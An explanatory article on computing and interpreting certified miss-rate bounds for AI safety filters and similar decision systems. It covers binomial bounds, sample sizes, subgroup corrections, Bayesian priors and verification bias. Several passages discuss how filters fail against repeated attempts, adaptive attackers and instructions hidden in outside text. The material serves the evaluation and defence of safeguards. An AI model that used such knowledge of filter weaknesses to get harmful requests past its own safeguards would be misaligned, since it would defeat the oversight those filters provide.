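# Certified miss-rate bounds for AI decision systems: how they are computed, how they fail, and when they must be renewed

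## What a certified miss-rate bound claims

A certified miss-rate bound applies to a system that decides which cases to stop and which to let through. It is a statistical guarantee that the system misses at most a given share of the cases it should stop, with a stated probability that the certifying procedure has erred. Such guarantees matter where a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm. Medical regulators demand them of tests for viruses. Lawyers who search a large document collection for a lawsuit face the same question when they estimate what share of the relevant documents their software has found. Developers of AI products now want a comparable figure for safety filters, which block prohibited requests to a language model. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which presents a general method for certifying machine-learning systems, traces this line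 of work back to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which are sets that cover a pre-specified fraction of a population.

### Counting misses

In this example, a filter receives one million requests a month, of which 5,000 are prohibited, so the *prevalence* of prohibited requests is 0.5%. The filter is a *decision system*, meaning a model together with its threshold, its prompt and the rules around it, and it either flags a request or lets it pass. A prohibited request is a *positive*, a case the system should flag. The filter can flag a positive (a catch) or pass it (a *miss*), and it can flag a permitted request (a false alarm) or correctly pass it.

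The *miss rate* is the share of positives that the filter lets pass. Suppose the operator's *tolerance*, written α, is 1%, which allows the filter to pass 50 prohibited requests a month. Suppose also that the filter passes exactly 50 and flags 2% of the 995,000 permitted requests, producing 19,900 false alarms. The table compares the filter's miss rate with three figures that readers easily mistake for it, and adds a useless filter that passes everything.

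| Measure | Filter at its limit | Filter that passes everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate (misses ÷ positives) | 50 ÷ 5,000 = 1% | 100% |
| Misses per decision (misses ÷ all requests) | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Overall accuracy (correct decisions ÷ all requests) | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Positives among passed requests (misses ÷ passed requests) | 0.0051% | 0.5% |

The useless filter has higher accuracy because almost all requests are permitted and it gets all of those right. Misses per decision look tiny for both filters, and they change with the prevalence of prohibited requests. If prohibited requests double to 10,000 and the filter doesn't change, 100 get through and misses per decision double, but the miss rate is still 1%.

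A guarantee on accuracy does not give a guarantee on the miss rate. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a paper on cost-efficient data filtering, points out that a theorem about overall accuracy does not automatically cover precision (the share of flagged cases that are positives) or recall (one minus the miss rate), because each is a ratio over its own population. Bounding the miss rate requires testing on positives, so a sample that contains none supports no useful bound, however many requests it holds.

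A miss-rate bound also does not limit false alarms, and a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which studies filters that refuse hazardous actions, notes that a poorly trained classifier gets the same bound on its misses as a good one but typically refuses more safe actions. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certified written instructions that turn a general language model into a filter, and measured the share of harmless inputs that passed. In one setting, which tested instructions that attackers had hidden in outside text, tightening α from 30% to 10% cut that share from 86% to 58%.

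### The claim and its two numbers

Write R for the system's true miss rate: the probability that it passes a case, given that the case is a positive. Nobody observes R directly. A tester draws a sample of labelled cases, runs the system on them, and applies a rule that ends either in a certificate or in a refusal to certify. The guarantee is:

Pr(the procedure certifies the system, and R > α) ≤ δ

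The probability is over the draw of the test data. If the system's miss rate exceeds α, the chance of drawing a sample that still leads to a certificate is at most δ, the *error probability*. The *confidence* is 1−δ. For the filter, δ is 5%, so the confidence is 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues have the user choose α and δ in advance, and their procedure abstains when it cannot control the risk.

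α and δ are both small percentages, but they measure different things. α limits the share of prohibited requests that get through, while δ limits the probability that an unlucky sample lets a bad filter pass the test. The simplest test draws 300 prohibited requests at random and certifies the filter only if it catches all of them. Exact binomial bounds extend this rule to tests with some misses. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a worse filter passes less often. Lowering δ to 1% requires about 460 prohibited requests, all of them caught. The larger test makes a wrong certificate rarer but doesn't improve the filter, which may still let one prohibited request in a hundred through. The certificate also doesn't cap the number of misses in any single month. At a true miss rate of 1%, the monthly count varies around 50 with a standard deviation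 of about seven.

No statistical argument yields the right value of α. In *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, Levy and Perl (2026) want a competent authority to set α publicly before testing begins. They compare α to a speed limit, which implies a number of accidents that society has accepted, and to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

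### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

The certificate's 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over a long series of valid applications, not any single bound (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). It is therefore not the probability that this filter misses at most 1%, because the filter's miss rate is a fixed number that either exceeds 1% or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* draws the same distinction between a confidence procedure, which is random, and a confidence interval, which is observed and fixed.

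The mistake is common even among trained people. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. Participants often misread confidence intervals as probability statements about the true value.

The gap between the two readings depends on which systems people submit. Suppose developers put 100 filters through the 300-request test, 90 with a miss rate of 1.1% and ten with a miss rate of 0.1%. Each bad filter passes with probability 3.6%, and each good one with probability 74%. On average, about three bad and seven good filters are certified, so roughly three certificates in ten are wrong, even though each bad filter had less than a 5% chance of passing. If 90 of the filters are good and ten are bad,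 only about one certificate in 200 is wrong. Calculating the probability that a particular filter's certificate is wrong therefore requires an estimate of how common good filters were before testing, which the test data do not provide.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) shows the effect in measured data. Its procedure certifies that at most 25% of the recordings selected for training simulated robots are unsafe, with δ = 10%. Haroon and Fleming redrew the calibration sample (the labelled cases set aside for certification) thousands of times per task. The probability of certifying wrongly stayed below 10% on every task, as the theory requires. But on the HalfCheetah task, the procedure certified in 24% of draws, and a fifth of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, it certified in about 5% of draws, and every certificate was wrong. On Walker2d, it certified in about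 half of the draws, and almost none of the certificates were wrong.

If the probability that a system is both certified and in violation is at most δ, then the probability that a given certificate is wrong is at most δ divided by the probability that the procedure certifies. This upper limit can reach 100% when certificates are rare. Haroon and Fleming estimate the certification rate from the labels already used, so that a user can compute the limit. In their check, the computed limit held in all 24 settings where the procedure certified in at least a tenth of draws, but in only one of the other 16. A certificate from a procedure that almost never certifies therefore deserves suspicion, and the computed limit is least reliable for such procedures.

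### What the certificate must name

"Miss rate below 1%, 95% confidence" is too incomplete to check. The table lists what a complete certificate records, with made-up entries for the filter.

| Item | Entry for the filter | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | Model, prompt and rules, release 3.2 | An operator can replace the model and keep the certificate |
| Threshold | Flag at a score of 0.30 or more | Any setting qualifies, including one that passes nearly everything |
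| Population | Prohibited requests from the product's own users | A test on easy, well-known attacks counts as much as one on real traffic |
| Unit of decision | One request | The 1% may refer to messages, conversations or users |
| Reference standard | Two reviewers who apply version 4 of the content policy | Nobody can settle whether a passed request was a miss |
| Tolerance α | 1% | There is no limit to hold the system to |
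| Error probability δ | 5% | Ten clean positives would do, a test that a filter at 1% survives nine times in ten |
| Test data and date | 300 positives, drawn in June 2026 | Readers cannot tell which attacks came into use after the test |

The unit of decision is perhaps the easiest of these items to overlook. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) covers AI agents that act in episodes of up to H steps. If the tolerance for unsafe *episodes* is α, its theorem requires a miss rate per *step* of α/H, because every step is another chance to fail. For the filter, a 1% limit per ten-message conversation becomes 0.1% per message, which takes about 3,000 positives under the all-clean rule instead of 300. A tester who samples and scores whole conversations avoids the factor of H, if those conversations resemble the ones in use.

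Repeated attempts raise the same issue. Jawad and colleagues gave attackers up to N tries per attack and counted a miss if any try got through. One filter prompt, produced by ordinary optimisation without a safety constraint, missed 37% of attacks with one try and 80% with 40. A prompt certified at α = 10% missed no more than 7% with up to 100 tries. That is encouraging, but Jawad and colleagues note that the certificate covers only single queries, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

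A United States federal rule on HIV tests illustrates most of these entries. eCFR's *Human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) nucleic acid (NAT) diagnostic and/or supplemental test* requires a clinical study in which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 99%, or 98% for tests at the point of care. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, so the 99% requirement puts an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, the same α as the filter's. The rule specifies the population (patients in the applicable risk categories, at several sites) and excludes uses such as screening blood donors. The reference standard is a comparator test that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved, so an infection that both tests overlook would not count as a miss. The rule does not specify whether the interval is one-sided, which would make δ 5%, or an ordinary two-sided one, which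 would make δ 2.5% because only the lower end matters here.

### Independent and exchangeable cases

The figure 0.99³⁰⁰ holds only if each of the 300 requests is a separate random draw from the population the certificate covers. Both Angelopoulos and colleagues and Jawad and colleagues make this assumption, known as independent and identically distributed sampling. If the 300 requests are really 30 attacks, each in ten rewordings, and the filter treats all rewordings of an attack alike, the test contains only 30 draws. A filter that misses 1% of attacks would then show no misses with probability 0.99³⁰, about 74%, rather than the advertised 5%.

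*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition. It requires every ordering of the cases to be equally probable, so that only chance determines which cases are tested and which come later. Suppose a filter misses exactly one of four prohibited requests, and three are tested before the fourth arrives in use. If the four are shuffled first, the chance that the missed one arrives in use is one in four. The cases are then exchangeable but not independent, because if the filter catches all three tested requests, it must miss the fourth. The cases are not exchangeable if they stay in date order and the missed one is a new trick that appeared last, because the filter then always catches the three tested requests and misses the fourth. Exchangeability is enough for guarantees that hold on average over calibration and test cases, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty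 Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) calls marginal. A marginal guarantee does not bound the miss rate of one particular deployed system with probability 1−δ.

Both conditions fail if the tester adjusts the filter on the test cases, because the filter then fits those cases better than new ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* therefore requires developers to fix the score before calibration. The conditions can also fail through distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from those tested. Jawad and colleagues say that changes in the attack mix or the user population can invalidate their certificate. They also exclude attackers who adapt to the filter. Such an attacker will resend a request that has passed, so the requests are not random draws.

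### Bounds over a population and proofs about every input

Even when the miss rate is below 1%, a particular request may get through every time. Formal verification aims at a stronger claim. A solver checks whether a mathematical property holds for *every* input in a defined region, with no sampling and no δ. Levy and Perl describe its use on small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, of about 300 neurons, and explain why it has not spread to large models. The problem is NP-complete, so in practice solvers cannot handle networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The solver also needs the model's weights, which vendors of commercial systems rarely share, whereas a statistical test needs only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. For a request filter, the solver would also have no property to check, because nobody has a formula that separates prohibited requests from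 permitted ones.

Sampling becomes impractical, though, when the tolerance is extremely small. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that after n independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at δ = 5% is about 3/n. The filter's 1% tolerance therefore requires about 300 trials without a failure, and a tolerance of one in a billion requires about three billion.

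The two methods can be combined. If a proof rules out failure for every input outside some region, and real inputs fall into that region with probability w, then the total failure probability is w times the failure probability inside it. If w is one in a million, meeting a one-in-a-billion target only requires showing that the failure probability inside the region is below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials drawn from that region. This reduction in trials depends on knowing w. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* leaves to future work the case where the distribution of inputs is itself estimated from data.

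## Computing the bound from a count of misses

A test that allows no misses is easy to analyse, but most real tests turn up a few. The tester then needs the largest miss rate that is plausible given the count. Suppose the system stays fixed, the tester draws n independent positives from the population the certificate covers, and the system misses k of them. The observed rate k/n is the natural estimate of the true miss rate R, but it falls below R in roughly half of all samples, so it cannot serve as an upper bound.

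### Inverting the binomial test

If the true miss rate were r, the number of misses would follow a binomial distribution:

Pr(at most k misses) = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1−r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n positives are misses. The probability of k or fewer misses falls as r rises, so the tester can reject every value of r for which this probability is below δ. The bound U is the largest value of r that is not rejected, and at U the probability equals δ. Statisticians call U the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*, after Clopper and Pearson, who published the method in 1934.

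U falls below the true rate R only if the tester rejected R. The tester rejects R only when the count of misses is so low that, at a true rate of R, the probability of that count or a lower one is below δ. Counts that low occur with probability less than δ, so U is at least R with probability 1−δ or more, for every possible R and every sample size.

There is a shortcut to the solution. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, and treat each number below r as a miss. The number of misses is then binomial, and there are at most k of them exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is r or more. That number follows a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, so

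U = the (1−δ) quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k)

Most statistical software computes this quantile directly. Jawad and colleagues use the formula to bound missed attacks. Suppose the filter from the running example receives 500 prohibited requests. The bound is 0.60% with no misses, 0.95% with one, and 1.25% with two. At α = 1%, the operator can certify the filter with one miss but not with two, although the observed rate with two misses is only 0.4%.

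The bound is often a little stricter than it needs to be, because misses come in whole numbers. A filter with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has at most one miss in 500 positives about 4.0% of the time, not 5%. The textbook normal approximation has the more dangerous fault of setting the bound too low. It adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, and with no misses the estimated standard error is zero, so even ten positives with no misses would give a bound of 0%.

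### Tests without a miss

With k = 0, the sum has a single term, and U solves (1−U)ⁿ = δ. The system meets the tolerance if (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1−α), which is negative, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α)

For small α, −ln(1−α) is close to α, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so at δ = 5% the tester needs about 3/α clean positives. This is the *rule of three*, which also explains the 3/n bound given earlier. At δ = 1% the constant rises from about 3 to 4.6. The table gives the exact numbers for δ = 5%, with a column for Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder method that some certification proposals use.

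| Tolerance α | Exact test, no misses | Rule of three | Hoeffding, no misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 1,497,867 |

Many programs print a two-sided 95% interval by default. Its upper end has an error probability of only 2.5%, so a tester who relies on it needs 368 clean positives at α = 1% instead of 299. The size of the population has little effect on this number. To certify the filter's record on the 5,000 prohibited requests of one past month, a tester would need about 285 of them, compared with 299 for an unlimited stream.

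Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. The true average exceeds the sample average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With no misses, the Hoeffding bound meets the tolerance once n reaches ln(1/δ) / (2α²). At α = 1%, that is about 15,000 positives, fifty times as many as the exact test requires. The gap widens as the tolerance shrinks, because the exact sample size grows with 1/α and Hoeffding's with 1/α². Hoeffding's inequality requires more positives because it has to hold for every possible average, including 50%, where the variance of yes-or-no outcomes peaks at 0.25, against about 0.01 at a miss rate of 1%. Hoeffding also proved a sharper version, which reduces to (1−α)ⁿ when there are no misses and so matches the exact test.

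The simple version is still useful when the tester scores outcomes on a scale, such as by the severity of each miss, because the binomial formula no longer applies. For plain counts of misses, its only advantage is convenience. Jawad and colleagues use the exact bound for missed attacks. They use a Hoeffding-type margin only for the share of harmless inputs that pass, where a loose figure doesn't weaken the safety claim.

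### The chance that a good system passes

The calculations so far only limit the chance of certifying a bad system. A developer also cares about *power*, the probability that a good system passes. Suppose the filter misses 0.5% of prohibited requests, half the tolerance. Its probability of catching all 299 prohibited requests in the test is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the plan fails this acceptable filter nearly four times in five.

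Allowing some misses helps if the sample grows to match. Each plan below uses the smallest sample that keeps the error probability at or below 5% when α = 1%.

| Misses allowed | Positives needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
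| 11 | 1,818 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The smallest design that gives a filter with a 0.5% miss rate at least an 80% chance of passing has 1,941 positives and allows 12 misses. To find it, the tester raises the number of allowed misses one at a time, for each number computes the smallest sample that limits the error to 5%, and stops when the filter's chance of passing reaches 80%. The design with 1,818 positives and 11 allowed misses falls just short of 80%.

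The number of positives needed depends on how far the system's true miss rate is below the limit. With a 1% limit, a filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance of passing with 473 positives. A filter at 0.9% would need roughly 59,000 positives for an 80% chance, and improving the filter would often be cheaper than enlarging the test. Developers who know they will face a 1% limit therefore have a reason to aim well below it.

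A refusal to certify can thus mean that the system is bad or that the sample was too small. In four of the twelve settings Jawad and colleagues tested, the procedure that generates its candidate prompts in advance certified none of its 20 candidates. They say this may be because small samples make the bound conservative or because no candidate was good enough. Their tolerances were far looser than 1%. With α = 10% and δ = 10%, 22 attacks without a miss would be enough to certify a single prompt.

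The tester has to choose the plan before seeing the results. If the tester extends the 299-request test to 473 requests whenever the first 299 produce one miss, a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 1% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Methods that allow repeated looks at the data use different bounds.

### Several subgroups at once

A filter can meet a 1% limit overall and still fail one group of users badly. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 monthly prohibited requests are in one language, and the filter misses 30 of them. If it also misses 20 of the other 4,900, it misses 50 in total, which is 1% of 5,000 and so meets the limit.

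An operator who wants a separate bound for each of ten languages runs into a problem of accumulation. If every bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 50%, and it is 40% if the samples are independent. The standard remedy is to give each of G groups an error probability of δ/G. The probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so all G bounds then hold together with probability at least 1−δ. With no misses, each group needs

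n ≥ ln(δ/G) / ln(1−α)

Ten languages at α = 1% and δ = 5% require 528 positives each, or 5,280 in total. The number required per group grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so even with 100 groups each would need just 757. The total is large mostly because each group needs its own sample. In the language with 100 prohibited requests a month, collecting 528 takes more than five months, even if the operator finds every one.

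The operator doesn't need the correction if it issues a single certificate for all ten languages, and only when all ten pass. That certificate is wrong only if a language with a miss rate above 1% passed its own test, which happens with probability at most 5%, so 299 positives per language are enough. The operator needs the correction if it publishes ten separate bounds or certifies whichever languages pass.

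The all-or-nothing rule reduces the test's power. A filter that misses only 0.1% of positives in every language has a 5% chance of passing all ten tests without a miss, because it must catch all 2,990 positives. If the plan allows up to three misses among 773 positives per language, the probability of passing rises to 92%, but the tests then need 7,730 positives in total, more than 25 times the sample for a single overall bound with no misses.

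### The limit for very small rates

Tighter tolerances quickly become impractical to certify. At α = 0.1%, the filter needs 2,995 clean positives, about 18 days' worth of prohibited requests. At 0.001%, it needs about 300,000, or five years' worth. The operator would have to find and label every prohibited request in that time without changing the filter.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy in real time, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few for a precise estimate.

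Butler and Finelli then tested whether developers could use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate the improvement from successive repairs, instead of testing the final version from scratch. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs they examined, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

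Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such extrapolation has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. In the command-and-control system they analysed, reaching an estimated mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took about 70 times that long. They don't reject the 10⁻⁹ target as absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, which seems a reasonable requirement, but nobody can show by testing that a new system meets it.

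Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second each, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. A request filter looks like such a system, because computers can run many test requests in parallel. But the limit on testing it is the supply of prohibited requests with reliable labels.

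Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the person or program that judges whether each output is correct. If the oracle never recognises a certain kind of failure, billions of further tests will not reveal it. They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that no claim beyond a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ is credible. Testing can support a claim at a given level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence differ from system to system.

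### A proposal for certificates at one in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that the authority that sets the tolerance also specify a range of small input changes that the system must withstand, such as sensor noise or altered phrasing. The developer then runs a statistical test and may deploy the system only if the resulting upper bound is within the tolerance. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test.

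The measurement itself is more doubtful. It relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one input the system classifies correctly and generates random variations of it. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the system assigns to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability that a variation changes the decision. gRoMA repeats this for many correctly classified inputs of one category, averages the probabilities, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

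Levy and Perl give the example of a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence and write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer compute the sample size in advance, but they leave out the calculation. Even with no misses, the developer would need ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests per second. The exact test with no misses needs 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, which takes 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, but at 10⁻⁹ developers couldn't run enough tests to certify any system with the inequality.

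If a tester drew one random variation of one random input at a time and counted changed decisions, the exact binomial bound would apply and the scores wouldn't have to be normal. The normality assumption matters a great deal at such small probabilities, because the estimate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are no data. In validation experiments that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates differed from exactly computed probabilities by less than 1%. For text with random typing errors, the estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good results for a robustness score, but an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times the tolerance. With typing errors, the scores also often fail the test for normality, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is then lost.

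Levy and Perl's case study of an automatic emergency brake also has a problem with units. The tolerance is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but the tools estimate a probability per variation of an image. If the camera delivers ten images per second and a single wrong decision counts as a failure, Butler and Finelli's conversion gives a limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. The exact test would then need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ samples. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and leave the certification of a deployed system to future work.

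More fundamentally, the proposed certificate measures how stable the system's correct decisions are, which is useful but does not bound the miss rate. The tools start only from inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so they never count an image in which the brake fails to detect the pedestrian. The request filter would get a perfect score even if it missed 20% of prohibited requests, as long as small rewordings never changed its decision on the other 80%. An authority that wants to limit misses could keep the two-stage procedure and replace the test with a Clopper–Pearson bound on fresh positives, at tolerances that such a test can reach.

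### What prior evidence buys

Testers usually know something about a filter before they test it, perhaps how earlier versions performed or how carefully the developer worked. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence. It describes the assessor's beliefs about the miss rate before the test with a *prior* distribution, then updates them with the test results. The result is a probability that this particular filter meets the tolerance, which a confidence level does not provide.

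With a Beta(a, b) prior, the updated distribution after k misses in n positives is Beta(a+k, b+n−k). If the assessor considers all miss rates equally likely beforehand (a = b = 1), 298 clean positives give a 95% probability that the rate is at most 1%, nearly matching the 299 required by the exact test. Other supposedly neutral priors are less cautious, such as the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), which reaches 95% after about 190 clean positives. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test about 15% of the time, so an assessor who uses this prior cannot also claim an error probability of 5%.

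Informative priors reduce the necessary sample further, to 99 clean positives for a Beta(1, 200) prior. But an assessor with this prior is 87% sure before any test that the filter meets the 1% tolerance. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at far smaller rates. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failure can give it only even odds of running that long again. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed it from the start. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such strong beliefs need a scientific foundation.

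*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The analysis considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the prior that gives this result as the most conservative set of beliefs that the stated knowledge allows.

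Suppose the assessor will say only that the filter's miss rate is at most ε = 0.1% with probability θ. The worst prior then places the probability θ exactly at 0.1% and the rest just above 1%, because among filters that violate the tolerance, those just above it pass most easily. After n clean positives, the probability that the filter meets the tolerance is at least

θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−α)ⁿ]

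To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs 569 clean positives if θ is 10%, 326 if θ is 50%, and 83 if θ is 90%. The assessor's prior belief must also be in a miss rate ε lower than the tolerance α. If ε = α, the terms in n cancel, and confidence stays at θ however many tests the filter passes.

Worst-case priors can look artificial. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that they concentrate all the probability on a few points, and that some sit on a boundary that the assessor's statements exclude. For those priors, the worst case is a limit that permitted priors approach. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the result converges to that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent, and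 mentions earlier work by Salako that uses a classifier's past performance to bound its reliability.

The method still depends on where θ comes from. Littlewood and Strigini examined the most obvious source, the developer's track record. If n earlier products all met the requirement, an assessor with no initial opinion should give the next one a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of meeting it. After ten successes, that is 92%. For the filter, a θ of 92% would reduce the test to about 60 prohibited requests without a miss. But the calculation assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are. It also assumes that the earlier releases did meet the requirement. Showing with 95% confidence that each of the ten missed at most 0.1% would have required testing each on about 3,000 prohibited requests without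 a miss.

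## Finding and labelling the cases the system should catch

The calculations so far assume a random sample of positives, and collecting one usually takes more work than any other part of the test. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample has to contain about 59,800 requests to yield 299 prohibited ones, and reviewers must label all of them because nobody knows in advance which ones are prohibited. At 30 seconds per request, that takes about 500 hours, and at a prevalence of 0.05% it would take about 5,000. Operators therefore look for faster ways to find positives, but most of these either weaken the guarantee or add an assumption to it.

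### Checking only the flagged requests

Positives are easiest to find among the requests the filter has already flagged. In the running example, the filter flags 24,850 requests a month, and one in five is prohibited, compared with one in 200 across all traffic. But a flagged request cannot be a miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged cases alone cannot bound the misses, however many labels there are. Their proof compares the real world with one in which the flagged cases are the same but every passed case is a positive. The tester sees identical labels in both worlds, so a procedure valid in both must allow for the possibility that every passed case is a miss.

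Medical researchers call a related error *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the reference test, and the analysis ignores this. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the reference test may be too invasive or expensive to give everyone, so doctors give it mostly to people who screen positive. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that this was the most frequent source of bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because pathologists could generally examine only the nodules that surgeons had removed.

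Checking a sample of the passed cases can still give the wrong miss rate if the analyst ignores the sampling rates. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives an example with 1,100 patients, of whom an algorithm flags 100 for a disease. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients and find 49 true cases among the flagged and three among the unflagged. The naive miss rate is 3/52, or about 6%. But the reviewers checked half of the flagged patients and only a twentieth of the unflagged ones, so the estimated totals are 98 caught and 60 missed cases, which gives a miss rate of about 38%.

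The corrected figure is still uncertain because it depends on three patients. The exact 95% upper bound for three cases in 50 is 14.8%, or 148 missed patients. That would put the miss rate at 60%, before allowing for any uncertainty in the count of 98 caught cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how unstable such corrections can be. In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, about 2% of those with below-median scores received the reference test. Over five repetitions, these tests found between zero and four missed cases. The corrected AUC, which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, ranged from 0.550 (nearly useless) to 0.852 (good).

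### Sampling the passed requests

Lawyers who search documents for a lawsuit can check for misses by drawing a random sample from the documents the search left out and counting the relevant ones. The share of relevant documents among all those left out is called *elusion*. For the filter, elusion is the share of prohibited requests among those it passed.

Suppose reviewers have labelled all 24,850 flagged requests and found 4,950 prohibited ones. The filter then meets the 1% tolerance if it missed at most 50, which is 0.0051% of the 975,150 requests it passed. To establish that rate with the exact binomial bound, reviewers would have to label about 58,400 passed requests and find no misses, or about 55,600 if the calculation allows for the finite size of the pool. This is almost as many labels as a random sample of all traffic would need, and the labels on the flagged requests are extra.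 Leaving out the flagged requests reduces the sample so little because the filter passes 97.5% of requests. For a system that flags 80% of cases, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that bounding the number of misses takes one-fifth as many labels if only the passed cases are sampled.

Choosing the requests more cleverly cannot remove most of this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any valid audit that rules out m or more misses among N₀ passed cases, and that succeeds with probability at least 1−β when there are no misses. On average, it must label at least

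(1−β−δ) N₀ / m

passed cases when there are no misses, even if it chooses each case in light of the labels so far. If the audit labels too few, m misses scattered at random will often escape it, and it will then behave exactly as if there were none. For the filter, with m = 51 and β and δ both 5%, the minimum is about 17,200 labels.

Document reviewers have often used much smaller samples. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) attributes a fixation on the number 2,399 to its being the sample size needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of the requests the filter passed is 19,500, nearly four times the number of prohibited requests in the whole month. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained no misses, the filter could have missed about 1,200 prohibited requests, a miss rate of nearly 20%.

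Low elusion is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate when positives are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers find no relevant sentences among 300 of the excluded ones, so the search missed at most 853, less than 1% of the collection. They also find 100 relevant sentences among 500 of the selected ones, so the search caught at least 4,983. Each bound has an error probability of 2.5%. Together, the bounds imply that the search found at least 85.3% of the relevant sentences, so the miss rate could still be more than 14%.

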